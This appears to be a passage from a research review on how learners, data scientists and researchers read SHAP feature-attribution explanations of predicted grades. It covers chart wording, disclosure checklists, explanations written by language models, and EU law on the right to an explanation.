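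### From the model to the world

Readers bring their own beliefs about the features to a chart. In a trial run, Jalali and colleagues found that participants relied on what they thought about labels such as "crime rate" instead of reading the explanation, so the researchers renamed the features F1 to F5 for the main study. A learner's chart has to use the real names, and most learners already have ideas about how quizzes and exam marks are connected.

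In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) measured how an explanation changes people's causal beliefs. They asked 93 people to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. They asked one group about nine factors, including an advanced degree, an office plant and a rented penthouse. A second group also learned that an AI system used these factors and predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. A third group received all of this information and a counterfactual explanation for each factor. One explanation said that the system would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had owned an office plant.

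Participants rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they expected people with each attribute to earn more, and how strongly they would recommend that Tom acquire it to raise his salary. Those who saw the explanations recommended the attributes significantly more strongly than either other group did. Their ratings of how well the attributes predicted salary did not differ significantly from those of the group that saw only the prediction. The explanations therefore seem to have made people treat the attributes more as causes. Recommendations were stronger mainly for attributes that few people would call causes, such as the plant and the penthouse. Every group strongly recommended getting a degree.

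A second experiment, with 271 people, added a notice for half of them. For those who saw counterfactual explanations, the notice stated that AI systems learn correlations, that the factors might not cause higher salaries, and that the explanations were also about correlations. It lowered their recommendations to about the level of people who saw only the prediction. That was still above the level of people who had never heard of the AI system, because in this experiment the prediction alone raised recommendations somewhat.

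The explanations had a fairly small effect, and the task was artificial, with factors that Tešić and Hahn had made up. People read in each explanation that changing one factor would reverse the prediction, but a Shapley bar doesn't show what a change would do. The experiments therefore support only by analogy the claim that readers misread a quiz bar as causal, and they don't show that a notice beside the bar would correct the misreading.

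### Can readers tell whether the model is any good?

A learner might also take a sensible-looking breakdown as a sign that the prediction is accurate. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, tested whether feature contributions help people recognise the better of two models. They showed 796 crowd workers pairs of bar charts, each explaining a model's price prediction for an Airbnb listing, and asked which model would be more accurate in the real world. One model was trained on listings in New York and the other on listings in Los Angeles. Both were used in New York, where the Los Angeles model was less accurate.

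Some participants saw SHAP values, and some saw the coefficients of simple linear models. A control group saw bars of random length, which Dinu and colleagues call a placebo explanation. People who saw SHAP values chose correctly 61.6% of the time, compared with 54.8% for the placebo. The results depended on the set of features:

| Chart | Basic features | With eight extra features |
|---|---|---|
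| SHAP values | 52.6% | 69.5% |
| Random bars | 49.5% | 60.2% |

The placebo group saw random bars, which carry no information, yet 60% of its answers were correct. The screen also showed each model's error on the current listing, and Dinu and colleagues suggest that people ignored the bars and picked the model with the smaller error. The instructions warned against this, but it would have given the right answer in five of the ten comparisons with the basic features and six of the ten with the larger set, almost exactly the placebo group's rates. SHAP values raised accuracy above those rates by about 3 percentage points in one case and 9 in the other.

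In the experiment, SHAP values helped a little, but people who saw them still chose the worse model in more than a third of comparisons. The participants were novices judging models of a kind they had probably never used, and the experiment did not ask them to predict what a model would do. The result is still relevant to a learner who wonders whether to believe a predicted score of 50.

### Experts who read explanations as facts about the data

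Data scientists also trust these charts too readily. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues watched 11 data scientists use explanation tools to look for common problems in models and data, and surveyed 197 more. The tools were the SHAP software and a program for building additive models, whose curves show exactly how each feature enters the prediction. Chromik and colleagues, describing the study, report that the data scientists took the charts at face value and failed to use them effectively to find the problems. Because the additive models' curves are exact, at least some of the trouble must come from how people read charts rather than from errors in the explanations.

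The clearest evidence that people read Shapley values as facts about the world comes from published research. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Ragodos, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined 150 business papers that used SHAP or LIME to explain a model, 91% of which used SHAP. It found that 42% of the papers drew conclusions about relationships in the data and not just about the model. Another 15% used wording that readers could take that way. These errors were no less common in top journals, which published 76% of the papers with clear errors and 73% of the whole sample.

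The errors took three forms. Some papers treated a positive Shapley value as evidence that a feature increases the outcome. Others used the values to rank features by how much they matter to the outcome, or to pick out the few that matter most. Several gave advice, including one that used SHAP to identify what drives hotel guests' satisfaction and told managers to plan their services accordingly. The percentages depend on how Ragodos and colleagues judged each paper's wording, and researchers can word a claim carelessly without misunderstanding the method. Sarpong and Commey also warn that confusing contributions with causal effects is a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes fields.

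To show what can go wrong, Ragodos and colleagues simulated 5,000 loan applications in which they knew the true effect of every feature. Credit score had the largest effect on approval, and being married had a small positive one. They trained a neural network that predicted 86% of decisions correctly, then used SHAP to explain its prediction for John, a married applicant. The longest bar was for late payments, not credit score, and the bar for being married was negative.

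John had no late payments in the past two years, while the average applicant in the simulation had about 12. The long bar for late payments is therefore a reasonable account of what set John apart, and is wrong only as a ranking of what matters to lenders. The negative bar for marriage, however, is an error. John was above average on that feature and its true effect was positive, so an exact breakdown of the true formula would have given it a positive bar. Either the network had learned the wrong relationship or the software had estimated the contribution badly. A researcher who took John's chart as a fact about lending would wrongly report that being married makes approval less likely.

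## What happened when learners were shown predictions with explanations?

Students who saw predicted grades with explanations often said they liked the explanations, but where researchers timed them, they spent little time reading the explanations. There is hardly any evidence that the explanations helped them learn. Most of the studies also can't separate the effects of the explanation and the prediction. To do that, researchers would have to show two groups the same prediction and explain it to only one.

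### Planning a term with iCoRA

*Showing Academic Performance Predictions during Term Planning* (Méndez, Galárraga and Chiluiza, 2021) tested the tool iCoRA at ESPOL, an engineering university in Ecuador. A student drags courses for the next term onto a panel, and iCoRA predicts a grade out of 10 for each. A "Why?" button beside each prediction opens a chart of SHAP feature contributions. In one example, taking a course for the first time raised the predicted grade, and the total difficulty of the courses planned for the term lowered it.

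Méndez and colleagues expected students to act on the contributions. For instance, if strict grading in the chosen courses was lowering the predictions, a student could take fewer courses or easier ones. This is the actionable reading of the contributions, but students can check it in iCoRA, which updates its predictions whenever they add or remove a course.

In the first study, 12 computer science students used iCoRA during individual video calls. They planned a term for a fictional student, choosing from courses borrowed from other programmes. The researchers generated the grades and difficulty figures at random and wrote linear formulas to make the predictions.

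Before the task, the students said they chose courses by workload, by the balance of hard and easy courses, or by the order of courses in the programme. Afterwards, all 12 named predicted performance as their main reason. iCoRA also predicted a range for the grade point average (GPA) that each plan would lead to. The plans students chose were on average at the 96th percentile of all the plans they had tried, ranked by the top of that range. The recordings showed that students often ignored workload and difficulty.

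Ten of the 12 students opened the "Why?" explanations and spent an average of 53 seconds on the first one. Eight opened a second, for an average of 12 seconds, and further use was rare. Some found the explanations wordy or hard to understand, even though contributions are simplest in a linear formula. The shorter second viewing could mean that students lost interest or had learned to read the chart. They may also have needed the reasons less because they could swap courses and watch the predictions change. The study did not test comprehension, so it can't distinguish these possibilities.

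### Eight ways to draw the same prediction

In the second study, 91 students each planned five terms, again for a fictional student and with synthetic data. They planned the first without predictions and saw a different display of the predicted grade for each of the other four. The researchers randomly assigned each student to one of two sets of four displays. The specific set made the grade easy to read, using an exact mark on a scale, a range, a bar and a row of stars. The vague set used a circle, a colour, a sentence and a face. The researchers left out 12 students who had chosen unrealistically many or few courses, so the results cover 42 students with the specific displays and 37 with the vague ones.

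Students with the specific displays chose courses with higher predicted grades and less work than they had chosen without predictions:

| Display | Average predicted grade | Average workload per course, hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 7.33 | 4.34 |
| Exact mark | 7.72 | 3.84 |
| Range | 7.63 | 3.93 |
| Bar | 7.62 | 4.02 |
| Stars | 7.61 | 3.97 |

The rise in predicted grade was significant for all four displays, but the fall in workload was significant only for the exact mark and the stars, not for the vague displays.

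This is weak evidence that specific displays affect choices more than vague ones. The task without predictions always came first, so practice may explain some of the change. These tests also looked at each group separately. When Méndez and colleagues compared the groups directly, the only significant difference in choices was that students picked more courses with the sentence than with the bar (5.2 against 4.4, p = 0.04). They ran 80 such comparisons, and about four would be significant by chance.

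Students no longer seemed to choose plans for their high predicted grades. The highest predicted grade in their chosen plan was on average at the 59th percentile of the plans they had tried, compared with the 87th in the first study. Méndez and colleagues suspect that seeing the predicted GPA, which they hid this time, caused the earlier behaviour. But they also changed the explanations and the displays, and nobody watched the students work.

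They had shortened the explanations by removing the written summary, but students still showed little interest. Students never opened an explanation in 49% of the tasks, and opened one more than once in only 11%. They spent an average of 14 seconds on explanations. They opened them more often when they saw the sentence or the face than when they saw the exact mark or the bar, perhaps because a vague display leaves more to explain. The size of that difference is uncertain, because the reported averages, such as 4.8 openings with the sentence and 2 with the bar, are hard to reconcile with students opening an explanation more than once in only 11% of tasks.

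### Liking an explanation

In *Assessing Perceived Trust and Satisfaction with Multiple Explanation Techniques* (2023), 51 bachelor's and 40 master's students in computing at the University of Maribor in Slovenia each saw a prediction of their grade in a course they were taking and rated several explanations of it. Three explanations showed the student's SHAP contributions: a bar chart, a few sentences, and a force plot, which lines up the features pushing the prediction up against those pushing it down. Three others described the model's accuracy, one showed how important each feature was overall, and one compared the student with other students.

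Both groups gave the bar chart the best trust and satisfaction ratings of the three SHAP formats, but the differences were mostly small. Among bachelor's students, the formats differed significantly on only one of eight satisfaction questions and none of the 12 trust questions. For how satisfying the formats were, these students gave 3.84 out of 5 to the bar chart, and 3.00 and 3.09 to the two accuracy formats they saw.

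Answers to another question suggest that students can rate an explanation highly and still misunderstand it. Students rated each format on the statement "This explanation shows me how accurate the model is". Bachelor's students gave their highest average rating (3.57) to a SHAP bar chart, which contains no information about accuracy, and rated it above the two formats that stated the model's accuracy or typical error. Master's students gave their highest average (4.14) to the chart of overall feature importance, which doesn't show accuracy either. Students may have been rating how much they liked the chart in general rather than answering the question. The study did not test what they understood.

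Everyone in the Maribor study saw explanations, so the study can compare explanation formats but can't show whether explaining a prediction increases trust in it. The paper cites two studies of whether explanations increase trust, but neither concerned predicted grades. Conijn and colleagues found that explaining automated essay scores made no difference to students' trust. Ooge and colleagues found that explaining recommended maths exercises raised adolescents' trust when they measured it with several questions, but not when they used only one. *Evaluation of LLM-based Explanations for a Learning Analytics Dashboard* (2025) compared a dashboard with and without explanations, but its 12 participants rated displays about simulated students.

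### Changes in study habits

Ramaswami, Susnjak and Mathrani (2023), in *Effectiveness of a Learning Analytics Dashboard for Increasing Student Engagement Levels*, looked at what students did after seeing a prediction. They invited about 500 students and gave the 30 who volunteered a dashboard called SensEnablr. It compared each student's marks and online activity with the class average and predicted whether the student was at high or low risk of not completing the course successfully. A simplified SHAP chart showed which features most affected the model's predictions overall. The dashboard explained each student's own prediction with if-then rules from a different method, not a Shapley breakdown, and used counterfactuals to give advice.

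Average activity on Moodle, the online learning platform, rose from 115 actions before students used the dashboard to 213 in the 15 days after (p = 0.033). The increase did not last into the following 15 days. The study had no control group, so the increase may have had other causes, such as an approaching deadline. A deadline is a less likely cause because students took different courses and started using the dashboard at different times.

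The share of participants the model classed as high risk also fell, from 59% in week 4 to 39% in week 6. But Moodle activity was one of the model's features, so students could have lowered their predicted risk just by clicking more.

In a survey, 80% of the students agreed that the dashboard had motivated them to continue learning, and 87% were positive about the explanation of their prediction. But two-thirds did not agree that it was clear how the system had reached the prediction.

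*Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Transparent Learning Analytics in Higher Education* (2026) describes a similar before-and-after study of 132 students on three online courses at a Romanian university. The dashboard showed how platform activity, submission patterns and engagement contributed to a predicted performance category. After its introduction, on-time submissions rose from 72% to 80%, and regular access rose by 12% among students whose engagement had been low. Some of that 12% could be regression to the mean, because many students picked out during an unusually inactive period will become more active anyway. In interviews, several students said they had changed their study routines, while some participants had trouble interpreting several indicators at once. The researchers also collected assessment results, but the abstract doesn't give any change in grades.

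Predictions can affect activity even without explanations. Ramaswami and colleagues summarise an experiment by Hellings and Haelermans in which programming students received a dashboard showing a predicted grade and a probability of success. Using the dashboard was associated with more online activity, but the experiment found no effect on exam grades. The increases in the SensEnablr and Romanian studies could therefore have come from the predictions alone, or from students seeing their own activity on a screen.

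### Does the explanation improve learning?

A randomised trial by Chen (2025), *When learning analytics dashboard is explainable*, did measure learning, but it used a different kind of explanation. Chen asked 39 university students, all non-native English speakers, to write the abstract of a research paper with help from a chatbot. A language model scored their work as they wrote. All the students saw the scores, and 22 could also read the model's reasoning and suggestions for improvement, and ask follow-up questions.

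Those 22 students averaged 90.0 out of 100 on a test about writing abstracts, compared with 81.8 for the other 17 (p = 0.026). The test had ten questions, so the difference is less than one question. The quality of the abstracts did not differ significantly (p = 0.52). The trial suggests that reasons, advice and dialogue may help when combined, but it does not show that reasons alone do. The scores were also marks for work in progress, not predictions. The language model's written reasoning could teach students something about writing by explaining why a paragraph scored badly, whereas a list of Shapley values with entries such as "quizzes completed: −4" teaches nothing about the subject of the quizzes.

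Advice based on Shapley values did no better than advice based on simple, fixed rules in a randomised trial by Hur, Lee and colleagues (*Using Machine Learning Explainability Methods to Personalize Interventions for Students*). The 73 students received advice on which statistics topic to study next. Scores rose by 10.9 points with the SHAP-based advice and by 18.0 with the rule-based advice, a difference that narrowly missed significance (p = 0.058). The students saw only the advice, not the Shapley values behind it.

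In September 2026, Padi and colleagues wrote that no one had yet tested whether instructors read SHAP explanations of knowledge-tracing models correctly, or whether acting on them improves learning. The table shows what the main studies of students measured.

| Study | What it measured | Did it isolate the explanation? |
|---|---|---|
| Méndez and colleagues, both studies | Liking, and behaviour in a simulated task | No, the "Why?" button came with every prediction |
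| *Assessing Perceived Trust and Satisfaction with Multiple Explanation Techniques* | Trust, satisfaction and self-rated understanding | No, it compared formats with one another |
| Ramaswami and colleagues | Liking, self-rated understanding and online activity | No, there was no control group |
| *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Transparent Learning Analytics in Higher Education* | Opinions, online activity and on-time submission | No, it compared results before and after |
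| Chen | Knowledge and writing quality | Partly, because the reasons came with advice and dialogue |

Unlike the experiments on loans and house prices, none of these studies tested whether students could say correctly what an explanation implied. In *Explainability in Educational Data Mining and Learning Analytics*, Gunasekara and Saarela examined ten reviews of research on education and found that none discussed how to measure the quality of an explanation. Individual studies may still have measured it, since some of the reviews were mainly about predicting performance and one covered papers from 2002 to 2015, before SHAP existed. Gunasekara and Saarela also cite a survey of explainable AI in general, which found that only one in five studies tested explanations with users.

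### Discouragement, and the cost of hiding the reasons

A low prediction may discourage a learner, and the breakdown could make this worse. Ramaswami and colleagues warn that students who see themselves falling behind others may become anxious, especially those at high risk of failing. They cite a review in which low-performing students found comparisons with peers stressful, while high-performing students found them motivating. They also describe a study by Valle and colleagues in which a dashboard with predicted grades helped only highly motivated students stay motivated.

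A Shapley breakdown compares a learner with peers, because it starts from their average prediction. In the linear example, a learner below average on every feature sees no positive bars. The chart is therefore most negative for the learners most likely to find comparisons stressful. None of the studies tested whether the chart discourages them. In the SensEnablr survey, 87% of the 30 students agreed that seeing their risk had improved their attitude to their studies, and the rest disagreed. However, all 30 had volunteered, and students who dread bad news may be less likely to do so.

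Reasons that a learner can't change may be especially discouraging. Afrin, Hamilton and Thevathyan (2022), in *On the Explanation of AI-based Student Success Prediction*, used SHAP to explain a model of exam marks for 505 students at an Australian university. Previous marks had the most influence, followed by age and gender, and being male raised the prediction. Kwakye (2024), in *Towards Transparent and Interpretable Predictions of Student Performance Using Explainable AI*, similarly found that a maths model for GCSEs, the exams that pupils in England usually take at 16, often raised predictions for boys and lowered them for girls. A girl who sees a negative bar beside "sex" can do nothing about it, and if she takes it as a cause, she may conclude that girls are worse at maths.

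Hiding the bar would spare her that message, but the model would still use her sex and predict the same low grade. She would see no reason to object, and her teachers might never learn of the problem. Afrin and colleagues also asked 1,658 students in Australia, Bangladesh and Saudi Arabia which features they considered fair to use in predictions, and opinions differed between groups. To judge their own college's model this way, students need to know which features it uses. The college could publish a list of features without showing anyone an individual breakdown. It could also stop using sex, although other features might still carry some of the same information.

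A list of features would not help a learner contest an error in their record, such as the extension that the platform counted as late. A learner who sees only "predicted score: 50" may also assume a reason, such as a lack of ability, when in fact missed quizzes lowered the prediction. If the number itself discourages learners, hiding the reasons will not help, and the college would have to consider withholding the prediction too.

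A "Why?" button is a compromise that lets learners choose whether to see an explanation. But students planning a term with iCoRA never pressed it in about half of the tasks, so they would have missed any errors in those explanations.

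## How can a breakdown be worded and drawn so that it claims no more than it shows?

Learners who do press a "Why?" button should not come away believing things that the numbers don't support. Much of the trouble lies in a chart's wording, which a provider can change without touching the calculation. Suppose the learner with a predicted score of 50 sees the lines on the left of this table. The lines on the right present the same breakdown more carefully. (The 400 learners and the range of 42 to 58 are made up for the example.)

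| Original line | Rewritten line |
|---|---|
| Your result: 50 | The model's prediction of your exam mark: 50. Last year, two thirds of learners with a prediction near 50 scored between 42 and 58. |
| Average: 60 | The model's average prediction for the 400 learners who took this course last year: 60 |
| Because of your prior grade: −6 | Already fixed: prior grade, 6 of the 10 points below the average prediction |
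| Too few quizzes cost you: −4 | Can still change: course activity (quizzes and forum posts), 4 of the 10 points below the average prediction |
| Forum posts: 0 | Merged with quizzes |

### What each change is for

Calling the 50 "your result" encourages the causal reading, because a learner who thinks of it as a mark will take the bars as what lowered it. Calling it "the model's prediction" makes clear where the number comes from. This recommendation rests on reasoning, because the studies of students compared kinds of display, not wording.

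The range is meant to stop the learner from treating 50 as certain. It shows how far past predictions missed, which matters more to a learner than the precision of the bars. With all 400 learners as background data, the software can calculate this linear model's bars exactly, so an interval for sampling error would have zero width. Méndez and colleagues showed students a range in their term-planning study but did not ask the students what they thought it meant.

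Naming the comparison group is meant to correct the belief that a bar describes the learner alone. The same prior grade contributed −6 when the comparison was with the whole cohort and +3 when it was with foundation-route learners. Sarpong and Commey argue that the value should depend on the comparison group, and that this is a fault only when someone hides the comparison or presents the result as the only possible one. Their argument also rests on the mathematics, and they did not test it on readers.

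"Because of" and "cost you" are causal phrases. Sarpong and Commey list three kinds of claim, all found in published papers, that contributions do not support without further assumptions:

- A feature caused the prediction.
- One more unit of a feature would change the prediction by the size of its contribution.
- One feature matters more than another for the real phenomenon.

"Cost you" also suggests that the learner once had the 4 points and could win them back. "4 of the 10 points below the average prediction" describes only the division. That wording works only when all the bars point the same way. In a comparison with the foundation-route group, the chart would have to say "3 points above" for prior grade and "2 points below" for quizzes. The nearest test is of Tešić and Hahn's notice about correlation, but that notice was added to salary predictions, so the test is only indirect evidence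 for deleting two phrases from a grade chart.

Separating fixed features from changeable ones is meant to prevent the actionable reading, in which a learner takes the longest bar, here prior grade, as the first thing to fix. But a learner may take the heading "can still change" to mean that changing the feature will help. Whether the two headings help or mislead learners is an open question.

### Merging quizzes and forum posts

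Separate rows make quizzes and forum posts look like separate facts about the learner. When their correlation is 0.8, the chart shows −4 and 0 with interventional values but −2.4 and −1.6 with conditional ones. Merging the rows gives a single bar of −4 in both cases. If the two features are exact duplicates, the merged bar is also −4 for all three equations that fit the data equally well. Merging therefore removes a difference that a learner cannot interpret. The difference disappears completely only because prior grade is unrelated to both features. If prior grade were correlated with quizzes too, conditional values would still move points between the prior grade bar and the merged bar.

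A developer can merge features by adding up their contributions or by having the software reveal them together as one feature. The two methods may give different results when features interact. In the model with an interaction between prior grade and quizzes, listing the quiz count twice shifted conditional credit from prior grade to quizzes. If the software always reveals all copies of the quiz count together, prior grade's contribution returns to −4 and that of quizzes to −2, however many copies the platform keeps.

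Merging also hides what each feature contributes. The model doesn't use forum posts, but a learner who sees a bar for "course activity" might start posting more and wonder why the prediction stays at 50. A merged bar of 0 could also hide values of +10 and −10 that cancel out. The chart could let learners expand the group, with a note that the model uses only the quiz count. Like the argument for most of the other changes, the argument for merging is based on how the values behave and provides little evidence of how learners would read the merged bar.

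### Pairing the chart with a second explanation

Better wording cannot supply information that the breakdown lacks. Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, doubt that disclaimers are enough. An explanation leaves out too many things to list, readers must understand a warning for it to work, and a warning teaches them nothing more about the model. They propose *complementary explanations*, which pair the first explanation with a second that addresses the wrong inferences readers are most likely to draw from it.

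In one example, a model predicts a patient's heart attack risk, and a feature attribution gives cholesterol the largest contribution. The patient may conclude that lowering cholesterol alone would be enough. A counterfactual corrects this by showing that a small drop in blood pressure together with more exercise would change the prediction. The counterfactual alone might make the patient think that blood pressure and exercise matter most, which the attribution corrects.

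To choose a pair, a designer first lists what each explanation conveys and what it leaves out. The second explanation should add something new, may be broader or more detailed than the first, should repeat little of it, and should still share enough context for readers to connect the two. Xuan and colleagues express the gain from adding explanation Y to explanation X as

$$IG(Y, X) = H(Y) - I(X;Y).$$

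H(Y) is the amount of intelligible information in Y, and I(X;Y) is the amount X and Y share. A counterfactual adds little to a set of decision rules, because both describe the feature values that lead to an outcome. A counterfactual and a chart of overall feature importance, by contrast, overlap so little that readers may not see how a change for one person relates to a ranking for everyone. The paper suggests ways to estimate H, such as the length of an explanation or its number of new concepts, but calculates no values for actual pairs, so the formula serves to organise a designer's judgement.

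Two additions to the chart would help the learner in the example most. The first is to show the learner's own value beside the average, such as 8 completed quizzes against an average of 12 at the same point last year. The learner could then see whether a negative bar goes with a low value or, as with late submissions, a high one. The second is a prediction from rerunning the model with changed inputs, such as "If you completed both remaining quizzes and nothing else changed, the model would predict 52." In the essay model that rewards a draft only if there is also a revision, this kind of prediction would show that a draft alone adds nothing to the predicted score.

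Both additions still describe the model, so the panel needs a sentence such as "We don't know how much your exam mark would change."

Xuan and colleagues left user testing for future work. In the 2026 interviews about Alex's credit score, showing three explanations together did not reliably correct people's assumptions, but the explanations were not labeled with the question each one answered. A provider could put "What makes up the gap from the average?" above the bars and "What would change the prediction?" above the rerun, though these labels would also need testing.

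### What a provider should disclose

A chart has room for only some of the choices made in producing it, and the rest can go on a linked page. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that report additive attributions. The table applies the checklist to the running example.

| Item | What the provider would report |
|---|---|
| Model and output | A linear model trained on last year's records, which predicts an exam mark |
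| Features and display | Prior grade, quizzes and forum posts, with the last two merged; signed points |
| Comparison group | All 400 learners who took the course last year |
| Value function | Interventional |
| Sets or orders of features | All eight sets |
| Axioms | Efficiency, symmetry, dummy and additivity |
| Approximation | None; otherwise the number of samples, the random seeds and the variation between runs |
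| Sanity checks | Whether the bars change when someone randomises the model or shuffles the exam marks before training |
| Faithfulness and stability | At least one measurement of each |
| Known failure modes | Quizzes and forum posts have a correlation of 0.8; contributions are not effects on the exam mark |

Sarpong and Commey's example report, for a credit-risk model with 14 features, fits in one paragraph. It includes a sanity check in which the trained model's attributions barely resembled those of the same model with random weights. Passing this check shows only that the explanation depends on what the model learned. An explanation that used a badly chosen comparison group would pass just as easily.

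The checklist is a proposal for authors and reviewers, not an agreed standard, and it leaves out some things learners need. None of its ten items covers the accuracy of the predictions, so a provider could complete it for a model that is barely more accurate than guessing. It also omits the learner's own recorded values. A learner can't spot that the platform counted an approved extension as late unless the page shows "late submissions: 3".

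### Letting a language model write the explanation

A language model can turn a list of contributions into prose, which many readers find easier than a bar chart, but it can also add claims that the list does not contain. In the tutorial chapter *LLMs for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, López-Pernas, Song and colleagues gave Gemma, a small open model, one student's Shapley values and asked it to explain them to teachers. Frequent lecture viewing contributed +0.06. Gemma correctly wrote that this raised the predicted grade, but added that revisiting lectures "helps students perform better", which is a claim about learning rather than about the prediction. The regularity of course views contributed −0.01, and Gemma suggested that irregular viewing may hinder grades, although this student was slightly more regular than average.

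Larger models make fewer mistakes of this kind. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) asked five language models to explain unfavourable predictions, including 100 about Portuguese secondary school students. A random forest had predicted each student's risk of failing the final year, and in the study's hypothetical scenario, the school would send students above a risk threshold to remedial classes. The language models received the student's record, the predicted risk, the threshold and the three features with the largest SHAP values. GPT-4o mini correctly stated whether a feature raised or lowered the risk 71% of the time, the lowest rate of the five, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest rate, 98%.

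In 86% of these errors across all four datasets, the text gave a feature that had counted in the person's favour as a reason for the bad outcome. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such statements plausible falsehoods. For a third of the students, all three top features pointed towards passing, and the explanations from two of the models included made-up risks. One text told students with no failed classes that their record showed "challenges in the past". The study flagged anyone with a predicted risk of at least 10%, which probably made this more common, because a student could have mostly favourable features and still need an explanation for a warning. An accurate explanation would have said that the main features counted in the student's favour and that the school had set a low threshold.

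Some texts also cited information that the predictive model had not used. GPT-4o mini mentioned health for 28% of students in poor health and 2% of the others, even though the researchers had told it in the prompt that the random forest did not use health. In nearly half of those mentions, the language model claimed that health affected the outcome. When the researchers changed healthy students' records to show bad health, mentions rose from 2% to 44%. Leaving health out of the prompt removed almost all of them. A college could likewise give the language model only the features in the breakdown.

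Software can catch some errors before a learner sees them. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026), one language model writes the explanation, and a second extracts each feature's rank, direction and value from it, compares them with the SHAP table, and sends corrections to the first if they don't match. This check would catch a favourable feature described as a risk, but not a claim like "revisiting lectures helps students perform better", because the table does not show what helps students.

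### What iLLuMinaTE's texts tell students

iLLuMinaTE is a system from the Swiss university EPFL that writes feedback for students on online courses. Swamy, Romano and colleagues (2024), in *iLLuMinaTE*, describe four steps:

1. A neural network predicts after five weeks whether a student will pass, using 45 features of online behaviour.
2. LIME or one of two counterfactual methods identifies the important features. The system does not use Shapley values.
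3. A language model writes a report, following one of eight sets of instructions. Most come from theories of how people explain things to each other. One, for instance, asks for causes that are unusual, recent and under the student's control.
4. A second prompt shortens the report to at most 200 words on the student's goal, their progress and two things to do next.

The researchers showed 114 university students explanations of predicted performance on three courses and asked them to imagine that the predictions were about them. Each choice offered three iLLuMinaTE explanations and the standard output of one of three explanation methods, so a student choosing at random would have picked iLLuMinaTE 75% of the time. Students picked it 89.52% of the time, clearly more than chance. They also rated iLLuMinaTE's texts as more useful, with one version scoring 4.18 out of 5 against 3.59 for the standard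 explanations. The two kinds of explanation differed in prose, charts and advice, so the study can't show which of these the students liked.

The paper also reports that performance improved by 13.5% to 20.7%, depending on the explanation method, but these gains are simulated. Students chose an action for the following week, such as attempting more problems, but did not carry it out. The researchers instead raised the matching features in simulated records and ran a prediction model on them. The result shows that the chosen actions would raise the prediction, which König and colleagues call acceptance, but this may not mean improvement in actual performance.

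iLLuMinaTE's texts do add causal claims, and the prompts ask for them. Several sets of instructions tell the language model to select "causes", although LIME and the counterfactual methods only describe how the prediction responds to its inputs. In one published sample, GPT-4o tells a student that more online sessions and video viewing "will enhance your understanding and performance". The same prompt forbids statements without sufficient evidence. It also forbids any mention of the prediction, so the student never learns that the advice comes from a model, or that the model was 99.74% confident that they would pass.

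The samples for that student contradict each other on basic facts. GPT-4o's text describes the student's engagement in week 5 as notably low, while Llama 3's praises it as high. The record showed a session count of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, so "high" is hard to defend. A few samples can't show how often such errors occur. The paper mainly checked whether the texts followed instructions, so a text that was told to name causes passes if it names them.

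For a breakdown with three rows, a fixed sentence with gaps for the numbers should be enough, such as the rewritten lines for this learner. It makes the same claim every time, so a teacher needs to check it only once. A language model is more useful for answering follow-up questions, because the provider can't write every answer in advance. The provider should then instruct the model not to make claims about what would improve the real score unless someone has measured that effect.

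### Models that are interpretable by design

Another approach is to build a model whose structure limits what needs explaining. *InterpretCC* (Swamy, Montariol and colleagues, 2024) proposes neural networks that use only some of the features for each learner. In the simpler version, called feature gating, one network selects which features to keep based on the learner's record. The software sets the rest to zero, and a second network makes the prediction from what remains.

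The other version, group routing, sorts the features into groups that people have chosen. For online courses, the researchers tried groups based on learning science, such as effort, regularity and proactivity, as well as groups taken from earlier papers and groups suggested by GPT-4. Each group has its own small network, called an expert, and the prediction is a weighted sum:

$$\text{prediction} = \sum_{i=1}^{K} G_i(x)\, f_i(x_i)$$

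K is the number of groups, $x_i$ holds the learner's features in group i, $f_i$ is the expert for that group, and $G_i(x)$ is the group's weight. A weight of 0 drops the whole group. If only the effort and regularity groups have nonzero weights, the learner could read that the prediction used only their effort and regularity, without any estimate from a separate explanation method.

This did not generally reduce accuracy on the four courses tested. Feature gating was more accurate than an ordinary neural network on three courses and about one percentage point less accurate on the fourth. An additive network, which keeps every feature, was more accurate than the ordinary network on one course and less accurate on the other three, by almost eight points in the worst case. The group routing results are less informative because the paper reports the best of several groupings.

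Swamy and colleagues say that their models support statements of the form "because and only because" the learner belongs to certain categories. "Only" is too strong because the network that sets the weights takes the whole record as input. A learner's forum posts could therefore determine whether the model uses their quizzes, even if the forum group itself has a weight of 0. The experts can also be black boxes, in which case a learner would know that the model used "effort" but not whether their effort raised or lowered the prediction, or what a change would do. An additive model shows both exactly but may need a curve for each of 45 features.

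In a user study, participants rated InterpretCC's explanations above those of other models for usefulness, trustworthiness and other qualities. The participants were 56 teachers, according to *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education*, so the ratings don't show what learners would understand. Designs of this kind don't settle the causal question either, because motivation can inflate the quiz coefficient even in a perfectly transparent model.

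### Would a Shapley list meet European law?

In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check (C-203/22). The court held that the EU's data protection law entitles people in this position to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result from their data. A complex formula is not enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step. The court suggested that telling people how far different data would have changed the result could be enough.

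The ruling concerns decisions made entirely by automated means that have legal or similarly serious effects. A predicted score on a course page would rarely qualify, but automatic exclusion from a course might. A Shapley list is easier to read than a formula and identifies the data the model used, but it does not show how different data would have changed the result. A list combined with reruns of the model would come much closer to what the court described.

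Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers decisions that people make with the help of certain high-risk systems, including some used in education. As Van den Bulck and colleagues quote it, an affected person has the right to obtain a "clear and meaningful explanation" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the Act's timetable in July 2026 but kept the general starting date of 2 August 2026. The exceptions in the amended text, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, do not include Article 86, so the right has formally applied since 2 August.

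The law firm Cuatrecasas reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems in education now start on 2 December 2027. The postponed rules include those that classify a system as high-risk, and it is unclear whether a learner can rely on Article 86 before they apply.

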